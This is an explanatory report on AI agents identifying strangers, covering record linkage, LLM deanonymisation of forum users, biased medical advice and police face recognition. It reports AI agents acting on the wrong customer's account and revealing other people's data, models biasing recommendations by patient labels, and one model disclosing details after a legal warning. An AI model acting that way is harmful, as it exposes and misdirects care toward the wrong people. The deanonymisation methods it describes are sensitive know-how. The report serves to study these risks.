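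An existing rule-based program found 99% of the true links (recall), but only 84% of the links it made were correct (precision). It gave a match score of 0.98 out of 1 to two men on a Pakistani list who had the same name but different fathers and identity numbers. The best language model, GPT-4o, reached about 99% on both measures. Claude Opus 4.5 had similar precision but found only 92% of the true links.

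These results look better than an agent's would in an emergency, because more than three quarters of the test pairs were true matches. GPT-4o wrongly linked about 4% of the non-matching pairs. If each comparison had an independent 4% chance of a false link, an agent that compared a patient with ten similar strangers would link the patient to at least one of them about a third of the time.

The instructions also favoured linking, because the models had to treat two records as the same entity unless they found a contradiction, and could not count missing data as evidence of a difference. That is reasonable when two sanctions lists describe one person in different ways. In a hospital, it would make a nearly empty file for another Maria Garcia look like a match, because the file has too little data to contradict the patient's details.

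In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) ran a test that closely resembles the invented search. Dasanaike took 2,000 North Carolina voters who had changed address between 2023 and 2025 and searched for each by name and birth year among a million voter records. In one version, Dasanaike removed the correct record for one voter in five, so the right answer for those voters was not to link them to any record.

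| Program | Claimed links that were right | True links found | Absent voters wrongly linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastLink (1969 method) | 99% | 92% | 1.8% |
| Splink (1969 method) | 97% | 93% | 8.8% |
| EnsembleLink (language models and spelling comparison) | 98% | 94% | 6.5% |
| fuzzylink (learns from GPT-5.2's judgements) | 99.6% | 94% | 1.0% |

The old method does almost as well as the new ones here because the voter records are tidy and nearly complete. The methods differ far more in the last column than in the others, and that column matters most for unidentified patients. At these rates, if only one patient in ten had a record, about 91% of fuzzylink's links would be right, compared with about 54% of Splink's.

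Language models have a much clearer advantage when names are in different scripts. Dasanaike matched names of people, places and organisations in six languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian, to their English forms. For one large set of names, the two programs based on the 1969 method found fewer than one in 20 of the matches, while EnsembleLink found about 70%, and 85% of the links it made were correct. But when the right name was missing from the list, EnsembleLink still linked about a third of the searches to a wrong name. A language model could so help find an immigrant's record that older software would miss, provided that someone checks the result.

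EnsembleLink took about ten minutes to link 1,000 people to a million records on a single graphics processor. Speed is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle when an agent has to find one patient in a file the hospital has already prepared for searching.

### Identifying people from what they write

An agent may also have clues but no name, such as an anonymous account on an unlocked phone or a confused patient's remarks about work. Linking them to a person once required suitable data or hours of investigation. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) repeated a classic experiment that matched anonymous film ratings to people. With only two known ratings, an agent using GPT-5 found the right person 79% of the time, compared with about 60% for the older statistical method. With eight ratings, both methods were right almost every time.

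In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an agent descriptions of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, with names and other direct identifiers removed. The agent searched the web and correctly named 226 users (67%). When it gave a name, it was wrong 10% of the time. All the users had publicly linked their accounts to their professional profiles, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

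In another test, the team linked professional profiles to forum accounts without searching the web. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidate accounts to 55% with 89,000. Like face search, the method gets less effective with more candidates, though the decline is gradual.

Lermen and colleagues also asked what happens when most of the people an agent looks for are not among the candidates. If π is the share who are, then

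precision = π × T ÷ (π × T + π × W + (1 − π) × F)

Here T is the share of those people the agent identifies correctly, W is the share it identifies as someone else, and F is the false positive identification rate. Researchers split Reddit accounts into an earlier and a later half and used them to estimate that the method could still find about 9% of people at 90% precision even if only one person in 10,000 had a match.

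That estimate is uncertain because it requires the false-match rate, F, to be about one in a million, and the test included only 5,000 people without a match. Finding no false matches among them is consistent with a true rate as high as about one in 1,700. At that rate, fewer than 2% of the matches would be right.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people, removed the names, and tested whether 15 combinations of models and settings could identify the people. The best combination identified just under half of them. For the six strongest combinations with web search, between 18% and 45% of all proposed names were right, compared with between 89% and 97% of the names that the models rated as high-confidence.

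An agent could report only its confident answers, but how accurate those are depends on the model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, names rated "high" were right 44% of the time and names rated "very high" 97%. Accuracy at the same rating can also change within one model. When Wen and Li turned off web search for DeepSeek-V4 Flash, the accuracy of its "very high" answers fell from 99% to 55%. A hospital that had tested the agent with a working connection would trust it far too much during a network failure.

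Three models identified between 15% and 28% of the interviewees without searching, using only what they had learned in training, so cutting off web access would not reliably prevent identification. With search, the five most accurate combinations took between 41 seconds and more than four minutes per person on average. That is fast enough for an ambulance journey, but a name found this way must still be linked to a medical record in the same way as any other.

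## How AI models use personal facts when they have them

An agent that has found the right record may still use it badly. Good's theorem, that free information never makes a decision worse on average, assumes that the agent uses the information well. In experiments, personal facts have changed language models' choices that those facts should not affect, and models have acted on the wrong person's record without checking.

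### Crash dilemmas with varied victims

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave language models 640 versions of the self-driving car dilemma. In each one, a car with failed brakes was about to kill one of two groups. The groups had one to five members and varied in age, gender, fitness or social status (doctor, executive, criminal or homeless person). The models included versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama and Qwen. They reasoned before choosing in some runs and explained their choice afterwards in others.

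When the groups differed in size, Samway and colleagues measured the share of extra lives each model saved. A model that always saved the larger group would score 100%.

| Trait that varied | Extra lives saved, reasoning first | Extra lives saved, choosing first |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 78% | 61% |
| Social status | 77% | 63% |
| Fitness | 80% | 65% |
| Gender | 82% | 67% |

Age and status seem to have made models slightly less likely to choose the larger group than gender did, but the gaps are small and some of the choices may have been close to random. Whether a model reasoned before or after choosing made a bigger difference. Samway and colleagues suggest that a model that chooses first relies more on associations about kinds of people that it learned in training, and then constructs a justification. An agent that has to decide quickly would be more likely to choose first.

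The models' stated reasons also depended on whether they reasoned before or after choosing. Samway and colleagues sorted these into reasons about outcomes, such as saving the most lives, and reasons about duties, such as treating everyone equally. Reasons about outcomes were more common by 5 percentage points when the models reasoned first and by 23 when they reasoned afterwards. Some answers made no sense. One model saved two men instead of two boys partly because the men supposedly had a longer life expectancy. Another argued for saving the group with the higher social standing, then saved five homeless people instead of five other men.

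None of the dilemmas specified whether anyone had children, but models mentioned dependants often enough that Samway and colleagues made them one of 16 categories of reasons. One model, choosing between a large man and a male athlete, listed dependants among the facts it lacked and then saved the athlete. If that model had been able to search a database, it might have looked up whether either man had dependants and used the answer to choose between them.

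Instructions can change how much weight a model gives to a personal relationship. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 27 trolley problems under ten moral instructions. The models chose to save a best friend over five strangers 81% of the time when told to follow family loyalty, compared with 13% when told to follow fairness. Their explanations contradicted their choices in 8% of cases with no particular moral instruction, and in 14% when they were told to follow moral duties.

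Training can have a similar effect. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of GPT-4o on economic games, one to pursue its own interest and one to act on rules that everyone could follow. They asked each version about a self-driving car that sacrifices its passengers to save more lives. The self-interested version always gave saving more lives the highest moral rating, but its score for willingness to buy such a car was 88 out of 100 when the scenario had it riding with a coworker and 20 when it was riding with a relative. The rule-following version scored about 66 in both cases. A personal agent could face this problem in practice if it found that one of two injured strangers was related to its owner.

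Newer models have replaced all the models tested in these three studies, so the results show which mistakes are possible but not how often current models make them.

### Medical advice that changed with the patient's label

In an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues changed only patients' social and demographic labels. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). Any consistent difference in the advice for the same case therefore came from the label.

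According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six or seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. All nine models showed these patterns, which neither clinical reasoning nor medical guidelines supported. These models are now out of date.

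Homelessness is a treatment fact when a hospital plans a discharge, but it doesn't show that the patient needs an invasive procedure. Labels like this can also act as ranking facts, even when a model considers one patient at a time, because a label that moves one patient up the queue for a scanner makes somebody else wait longer.

*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found similar problems in three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. Their output varied with patients' sex, ethnicity, income and insurance, and less often with education. Qwen more often suggested transferring uninsured patients, and rated women's need for pain medication lower than men's.

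These findings support Schurz's case for retrieving only directly relevant facts. An agent that opens a whole file may also read the patient's income, housing status and sexual orientation. Any of these could distort its advice, even if the file is accurate and belongs to the right patient.

### Choosing which facts to gather

In those experiments, the researchers decided which facts the models received. Microsoft has tested a medical system, MAI-DxO, that decides what to ask. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, June 2025) reports that the system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. That was more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians, and the system did it more cost-effectively.

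These results suggest that an AI system can gather medical information well. After each answer, the system had to apply the idea of value of information by judging which question or test would be most useful next. But the study doesn't test identity lookup. Every answer and test result belonged to the patient in the case, so the system never had to work out who the patient was, choose between two files or consider that a result might be someone else's. It also diagnosed one patient at a time, so it had no reason to look for ranking facts.

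Noticing that a moral decision depends on a missing fact is a different skill. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to list the morally relevant features of a situation and any further information they would want. In each of two experiments, almost 600 people compared pairs of answers without being told which came from models and which from humans.

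On 12 dilemmas from earlier research, four of the six models did better than the human respondents at naming missing information. Kilov and colleagues then wrote 12 new cases that buried the important details among irrelevant ones. On these, only Gemini 1.5 Flash kept a clear advantage at naming missing information, and three models did worse than people at picking out the important details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet trailed people by the most. Based on its estimated score, judges would prefer its answer to a human one about 41% of the time.

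The comparison somewhat favored the humans, because the researchers selected the best human answer for each case. All six models are now obsolete. More importantly, the researchers explicitly asked what information was missing. An agent in an emergency department would have to notice without being asked that nobody had checked for allergies, and the clue might be one line in a long set of notes.

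### Choices under time pressure

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested whether agents make consistent decisions when time is short. They placed nine models in three simulated jobs, each of which ended in a single choice to act or not to act:

- stopping a chemical leak without the required approval
- recommending a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer
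- telling a prospective bank customer how the company uses personal data, instead of just linking to the privacy policy.

The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings with the same morally relevant facts, and at five levels of seriousness. They ran every combination 100 times. Rewording alone changed how often a model acted by up to 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one scenario. In the bank scenario, six models acted about half the time.

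Models responded more sensibly when a relevant fact changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan to an elderly customer 96% of the time when the extra cost was trivial, but 2% when it would take half the customer's monthly pension.

Libert and colleagues also added facts that settled each dilemma: everyone involved wanted the same choice, and the rules allowed it. In the bank scenario, GPT-5.4 then chose correctly almost every time, after being erratic before. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly only about 72% of the time. It had always disclosed the details when the case was unclear, and it sometimes still disclosed them after the legal team had warned that the details contained errors.

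A confirmed allergy resembles the facts that settled these dilemmas, while a choice between two patients for one bed is closer to the original versions. The results suggest that agents would handle treatment facts more reliably than choices between patients. That conclusion is tentative, because none of the three scenarios involved identifying anyone, and several of the models now have successors. Medical staff describe the same allergy in many ways, so a hospital should test its agent with many wordings.

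### When the search returns someone else

The experiment closest to an identity lookup simulated customer service. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight when two reservations matched the name. The request didn't show which one the user meant, so a careful agent would investigate or ask. The researchers varied how much the search tool revealed and measured how often agents cancelled a reservation anyway.

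| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Three newer agents |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

The newer agents, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, did much better whenever the search results included a sign of a second match. When the results showed a count of two, the agents always opened the other reservation and then held off on acting. Without such a sign, they acted almost every time. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent can avoid this by being more careful, because if the search looks the same whether one record matches or two, the agent must act equally often in both cases, at least until it asks somebody. An unconscious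 patient can't answer, so a hospital's search tool has to show when there is a second Maria Garcia.

Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postal code to an existing test of retail agents. When the tool returned only the wrong customer, 13 earlier agents changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations and revealed some of that person's data in more than 90%. Two newer agents changed the wrong account in about a fifth of conversations.

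Returning both customers reduced wrong changes to about 4% of conversations when the user knew their own street address. But the agents usually read both profiles to tell the customers apart, and in 30% of conversations they repeated details from the other customer's profile or orders. In a hospital, the same approach would mean opening another patient's medical file to rule it out.

The best tool required the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched. This design prevented both kinds of error, and agents using it completed 66.5% of tasks, about the same as when there was only one customer. If a patient is unconscious, staff may still find their street on a letter or prescription.

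Agents were better at catching a false statement about a record they had already found. In one set of tasks, the user asked for an action such as deleting a folder, which contained one file. When the user also said the folder was empty, the share of runs in which 27 earlier agents went ahead fell from 67% to 28%. The false statement seems to have given them something to check. Similarly, a relative's remark that a patient has no allergies might lead an agent to notice an allergy listed in the patient's file.

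Other privacy tests focus on what agents pass on. *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (2025), for example, tests agents that can use email and messaging, and includes a fictional client who tells a lawyer about allegations of embezzlement and bribery. Tests of identity lookup should also count what an agent opens, because reading the wrong patient's psychiatric history is an intrusion even if the agent never repeats it.

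An agent can also mix up the people in its memory. *ICM-Bench* (2026) describes an error by M3-Agent, a system that links faces and voices in video to lasting identities. In one clip, two visibly different people discussed a software fault, and the system attributed both sides of the conversation to the same person. If a visitor at a patient's bedside mentioned their own allergy, an agent that made a similar mistake could record it as the patient's.

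### Mistakes in reading images

An agent may have to read a wristband, a driving licence or a medicine label before it can search. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The top five models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four similar ones, and those five models averaged only 86% when they had to answer every question in a group correctly four times.

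Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. Models were also relatively weak at reading text in images, which people found easy. More reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. For Gemini 4 Carbon, switching from low to high effort raised the consistency score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3 on vision tasks.

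In 40% of the failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Even an error that small can matter, because one wrong digit in a hospital number can open another patient's file. OpenAI's models expressed doubt in only 7% of their failures, Google's in 14% and Anthropic's in 39%.

These rates overstate how often a model would misread an ordinary wristband, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. Even so, the best model's single-try accuracy of 97.8% is below the roughly 99.3% needed at each step in the earlier resuscitation example. Software that checks the name and date of birth against the number would catch many misread digits.

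Models did far worse on harder visual tasks in July. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models on 85 tasks, which included counting shapes and regions. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of them, while three people averaged 96%. OpenAI has since released several newer models, so current systems may do better.

### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

No known published experiment has given an agent an optional identity-lookup tool in an emergency. Wen and Li showed with interviews that models can identify people when asked to, but their work doesn't show whether an agent would choose to identify a stranger, which fields it would open, or whether it would act before the search finished.

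An experiment could put current models in charge of a simulated emergency department. Each model could examine the patient, ask staff, search for the patient's identity, open individual fields in the patient's record, or act. Each step would take simulated time, during which the patient might get worse. A control group would have no search tool, so researchers could measure whether the tool improved outcomes overall.

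The researchers would randomly vary whether the file belonged to the patient and tell the agent how reliable the match was. The earlier invented examples would be a hard test, because a 90% match is enough to act on an allergy but not on a refusal of resuscitation. An agent would wrongly follow the refusal if it treated every match as certain, and would wrongly give the antibiotic if it required near-certainty for every decision.

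Other runs would include two patients and one free bed. The files would contain medical facts that should affect the choice, along with ranking facts such as whether each patient has children. Researchers could record whether the agent opened the family field, then swap its contents between the two patients and run the case again. If the agent's choice also switched, it was using the field, even if it gave other reasons. Swapping income or ethnicity would test for the kind of bias Omar and colleagues found.

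Tests should also vary the amount of medical information, since an agent may rely more on social labels when it knows little else. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) varied both the patient descriptions and the clinical detail in 100 invented emergency cases.

To be 95% confident that an agent obeys a stranger's refusal of resuscitation less than 1% of the time, researchers would need about 300 independent runs without that error. Repeating one prompt 300 times would not be enough, because Libert and colleagues found that an agent can act consistently under one wording of a prompt and do the opposite under another.

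## What happens when identity lookups are used in the field

Police and immigration officers already use face recognition to identify strangers, sometimes within seconds of meeting them. A person decides what to do with the result in nearly all of these systems, so they show how lookups go wrong and how their use spreads, but give only indirect evidence of what an AI agent would do if it acted alone. Officers are also usually looking for someone to stop or arrest, rather than trying to help the person as a doctor would.

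### Mobile Fortify

Officers from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection use a phone app called Mobile Fortify on the street. An officer points the phone's camera at someone's face, and the app searches government databases and returns biographical details. It also shows whether the person has an order of removal, which is a ruling that they must leave the country. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) describes the app.

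The app carries out the first four steps of a lookup, from scanning the face to retrieving the fact, and leaves the action to the officer. Officers use a removal order to decide whether to detain the person in front of them, so that person has a strong reason to avoid the scan. A removal order differs from a treatment fact because it doesn't help the person it applies to, and from a ranking fact because officers don't use it to choose between two people.

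*Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) reports that officers used the app in early 2026 during a large enforcement campaign in Minnesota. It points out that officers don't know people's immigration status when they first meet them, so they collect details about citizens as well as immigrants. They can also look up relatives, neighbours and people observing the arrests. A hospital agent would face a similar problem, because it can't know whether a patient has a recorded allergy until it has identified the patient. But the patient might benefit from the search, unlike a citizen identified on a pavement in Minneapolis.

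In one documented case, the app misidentified the same woman twice, giving a different wrong name each time. Because the names differed, it was clear that at least one was wrong. If both scans had returned the same lookalike, the second would have seemed to confirm the first when it had only repeated the error. Scanning a patient's face again is a weak check for the same reason. A date of birth on a letter in the patient's pocket would be a better one.

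Officers can catch some errors by looking at a person's documents, but only if they are willing to believe the documents. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had called a match a "definitive" determination of someone's status and had said an officer could follow it even if the person had an American birth certificate. A birth certificate can be forged or borrowed, but it is a useful check on a face search because its errors have different causes.

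The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees both agencies, has defended the app as lawful. It says the app uses a high matching threshold and searches only limited immigration datasets, but Cox describes a much wider range of government databases. A high threshold reduces false matches, but outsiders can't tell by how much without a measured error rate for photographs taken in the street.

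ICE also plans to give a second app to more than 1,200 local police departments in 32 states, according to Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026). The app would search 250 million records, and it would need a very strict match threshold, as the earlier calculation for a gallery of that size showed. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported that some local police already had an ICE face recognition app by June.

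Nate Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union told Cox that the app would draw local police into immigration decisions they have no training for. He also objected that the system produces false matches and stores people's data for 15 years. Gurmu and colleagues add that agencies can combine stored face data with other information and share it, so a scan made for one purpose may be used for a different one years later.

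The Minnesota campaign also disrupted people's access to health care, according to Gurmu and colleagues. Face recognition was only one part of the campaign, so nobody can attribute the whole disruption to the app. But the disruption makes the earlier worry about people avoiding hospitals more concrete. An injured person who has heard that a face scan can lead to deportation may stay away without knowing whether the hospital's scanner is connected to ICE.

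### Live face recognition in Britain

British police use live face recognition, which the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* describes as a real-time aid for locating people the police are looking for. Cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and the software alerts officers when a face scores above a threshold. Officers then compare the two images and decide whether to stop the person.

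The Metropolitan Police ran a six-month pilot of live facial recognition in Croydon, in south London, with cameras temporarily attached to lampposts and similar structures. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. One arrest led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender. The force planned to install similar cameras in the West End by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

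A trial on London's railways had much weaker results. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, but got one false match and made no arrests directly from face recognition. The difference from Croydon might come from the watchlist, where and when police scanned, or how many wanted people passed by, but we can't tell which from the totals alone.

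Two larger sets of figures give a better idea of the error rate. In the year to September 2025, 2,067 of the Met's 2,077 live alerts were correct and police made 962 arrests, according to official figures reported by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. The Met scanned about 3.1 million faces in that period. Police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces in five months, made 122 arrests and had nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

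| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon pilot | Over 470,000 | 173 | Not given |
| London rail trial | Over 500,000 | None directly | 1 |
| Western Australia trial | 1,380,882 | 122 | 9 |
| Metropolitan Police, one year | About 3.1 million | 962 | 10 |

These are counts of faces, so a commuter who passes the same camera every morning can appear many times.

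Civil Liberties Australia disputes how police in Western Australia calculated their error rate, which depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Nine errors in 1.38 million faces is about one in 153,000. But if every correct alert had led to an arrest, there would have been 131 alerts, about 7% of them wrong. The true share of wrong alerts was probably lower, since police don't arrest everyone they correctly identify. In London, fewer than half of the correct alerts led to an arrest.

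The first figure, the chance that the camera will wrongly flag a given person, matters to someone walking to the shops. An officer who has just received an alert, or an agent deciding whether to act on one, needs the second figure, the chance that an alert is wrong. For the Met, that was about one in 200.

According to the Met, eight of the ten people it wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure a difference between groups precisely, but the pattern is consistent with differences that laboratories have found in other software.

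### Why these results don't carry over to identifying strangers

A watchlist search makes few mistakes partly because the list is short. The Met had ten false alerts in 3.1 million scans, or one in 310,000. At that rate, the 470,000 people in Croydon would produce one or two. If the Met's lists averaged 16,000 people, a list of 16 million would be a thousand times as long. Comparing each passer-by with that list, using the same software and threshold, should produce about a thousand times as many false alerts, or roughly 1,500 in six months (eight a day). A list of 16 million is realistic for a national database, since the one that British police search after a crime holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST.

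The police can also tolerate missed matches. Almost no one who passes the cameras is on the watchlist, so the right result for almost every face is no alert. If the software fails to recognise a wanted man because he is looking at his phone, the police lose one chance to find him and may get another. They can therefore set a high threshold. An agent that had to identify every unknown patient might get no result for many of them if its threshold were high enough to prevent false matches.

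The published counts don't include wanted people who walked past the cameras unrecognised, because nobody knows how many there were. To measure the miss rate, police would have to add volunteers to the watchlist and send them past the cameras.

Police also choose where to put the cameras and which photographs to put on the watchlist, while an ambulance crew has to work in whatever conditions it finds at the roadside. Someone wrongly flagged in the street can speak up and show a bank card to prove who they are, but an unconscious patient can't correct a mistaken match.

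Police can have problems with face recognition even when they choose the conditions in which they use it. Essex Police stopped using live face recognition after finding potential accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). However, South Wales Police says its use of the technology has never led to a wrongful arrest and its live system has had no false alerts for several years, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit*.

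Live face recognition has spread quickly. Thirteen of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using it by March 2026, according to POST. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* reports that the government supplied ten camera vans to seven forces, and that Bedfordshire then lent its vans to Cambridgeshire. By borrowing vans, a force can start scanning faces without buying anything.

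Mark Rowley, commissioner of the Metropolitan Police (the Met), calls live face recognition one of the biggest breakthroughs in policing. A court has found that the Met's policy complies with human rights law and contains clear safeguards, according to the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. The campaign group Big Brother Watch wants the Met to stop using the technology until Parliament passes a law on it. In November, the government promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

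### Face checks by phone

Some British officers can also use a phone app to photograph someone they meet and search for the face. This is closer to an identity lookup by an AI agent, because the officer starts with a stranger who may not be on any watchlist. South Wales Police launched its app in late 2024 and said officers could also use it to identify people who were unconscious or had died.

South Wales Police scanned the faces of 257 adults and 14 children in 2025, and two of the children were under ten. More than half of those scanned were suspects, unlawfully at large or in breach of bail conditions. The next most common reason was that officers thought the person posed a risk of harm. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Guardian*.

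Ethnic minority people made up 24% of those scanned, compared with about 7% of the local population and 11% of people arrested. Officers chose whom to scan, so more accurate software would not remove this difference. A hospital could check for the same problem by comparing the patients whose faces its agent searches with all patients who arrive unable to give a name.

The force said the figures raised concerns about disproportionality and that it was reviewing its approach. It made 271 scans in a year, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of faces scanned in Croydon, because an officer has to choose each person to scan. *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* (Wilding and Dathan, 2026) reports that other British forces are adopting phone checks, and that at least one has discussed running face recognition on live video from officers' body cameras. That could remove the limit, because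 a camera could search for everyone the officer passes.

### Searches after a crime

British police most often use face recognition after a crime, when they have an image of a suspect from CCTV, a phone or social media. The software compares this image with custody photographs and lists the most similar people. An operator looks through the list and passes possible matches to investigators. The list may contain no one who was at the scene, so the result depends heavily on the checks that follow. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a face recognition vendor, puts the number of these searches at 291,341.

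Government-commissioned tests found bias in the software used for these searches. In *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, officials say the police are confident that their training and procedures protect the public from this bias. The officials still asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, to examine how forces use the searches.

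The inspectors' findings, published in November 2026, gave much less reason for confidence, according to Bot Mutiny. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only intelligence, which they had to check before acting. Others knew but didn't always look for enough supporting evidence. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action.

Some mistakes began before the search, when users uploaded blurred images or images with several faces, which made reliable matches less likely. Police had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so the gallery included people who should not have been in it. The software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, so careless checking would harm them more.

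Pete Fussey, a University of Southampton professor who used to advise police on face recognition, notes that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny, yet some investigators accepted the computer's suggestions without question. A doctor who approves whatever a hospital's agent finds would be no better a safeguard than those investigators.

The National Police Chiefs' Council responded that the police remain committed to using the searches ethically and proportionately. But Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained when a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the version with the known bias.

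Investigators can see every lead they lose, but they may never learn which extra names belonged to innocent people, so they have an incentive to accept more names. A hospital would create the same incentive if it judged its agent only by how often it found a name. It would be safer to also count wrong matches and correct reports of "no match".

The ICO, the UK's privacy regulator, has also audited police use of face recognition. In August 2026 it published lessons from five forces, with 107 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Muncaster's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (2026) reports that compliance with data protection requirements was mixed, and was better in live use than in searches after a crime.

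One possible reason is that live deployments are more visible. Each is a planned event with a watchlist, a start time and officers watching for alerts, whereas an investigator can run a search from a desk at any time. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch says police don't log their use of these searches, so people could become suspects without ever knowing why. An agent's searches would be even less visible, unless the hospital or company running it kept a log.

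### Smart glasses

People outside the police can also identify strangers. In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, combined Meta's camera glasses with a public face search engine, a language model, and websites that publish people's personal details. In a video, they used the glasses to identify strangers and greeted some of them as if they had met before. Their system could find a person's home address, phone number and relatives. The students said they wanted to warn the public, and they did not release the software.

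The students' contribution was to link existing products so that the result of one search started the next. An AI agent can now do this without custom software. The demonstration also supports the earlier point that a bystander's agent can find ranking facts more easily than treatment facts.

A video of successful searches can't show how often such a system is wrong. Its errors could be hard to notice, because a false face match would lead to another person's real name, address and relatives. These details would be consistent with one another, which might make the wearer more confident in the match.

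Meta has worked on a similar feature of its own. In February 2026, the *New York Times* reported that Meta was considering adding face recognition, called Name Tag, to its glasses. Meta said it was still considering its options and would take a thoughtful approach before releasing anything. In June, *Wired* found code for the feature in Meta's AI app (Campbell, 2026, *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature*). The code shows that engineers had worked on the feature, but it doesn't show that Meta had decided to launch it.

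According to the *New York Times*, Meta was considering whether the glasses should recognise only people connected to the wearer on its services or also strangers with public accounts. The first option would search a gallery of perhaps a few hundred people, so, like a police watchlist, it should produce few false matches. But in an emergency, it would mostly identify people the wearer could already recognise.

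The second option could identify an unconscious stranger, but it would require a far larger gallery. Anyone wearing the glasses could then identify a person who had opened a public account to share holiday photographs. If Meta combined this feature with its agent, Muse, the agent could receive the person's name directly and search for more information about them.

### Wrongful arrests

On 14 July 2025, police arrested Angela Lipps while she was babysitting at her home in Tennessee. Prosecutors in North Dakota had charged her with bank fraud after software searched billions of photographs from the internet and selected her as a likely match. She had never been to North Dakota. She spent more than five months in jail, first in Tennessee until October and then in Fargo until 24 December, when a judge dismissed the charges. She left in winter wearing the summer clothes she had been arrested in.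 Vagle recounts the case in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*.

Lipps had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Vagle argues that police would easily have found this if they had investigated before arresting her. The software's maker said that trained police had to corroborate its results independently. Police in West Fargo admitted "a few errors", including their reliance on a partner agency's use of AI tools. It is unclear how much corroboration anyone did.

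When one organisation runs the search and another acts on the result, each can assume that the other has checked the match, and this could easily happen in an emergency. If an ambulance crew's agent identifies a patient from a photograph and sends the name ahead, the hospital's agent may treat the name as fact and open the matching record. The first agent should pass on how it found the name and how sure it is, and the second should check the name against something other than the photograph.

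Lipps's case also shows that a person can have strong evidence of an error for months without anyone acting on it. Vagle attributes such failures partly to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. People may regard software as an impartial expert, and accepting an answer is easier than looking for reasons to doubt it.

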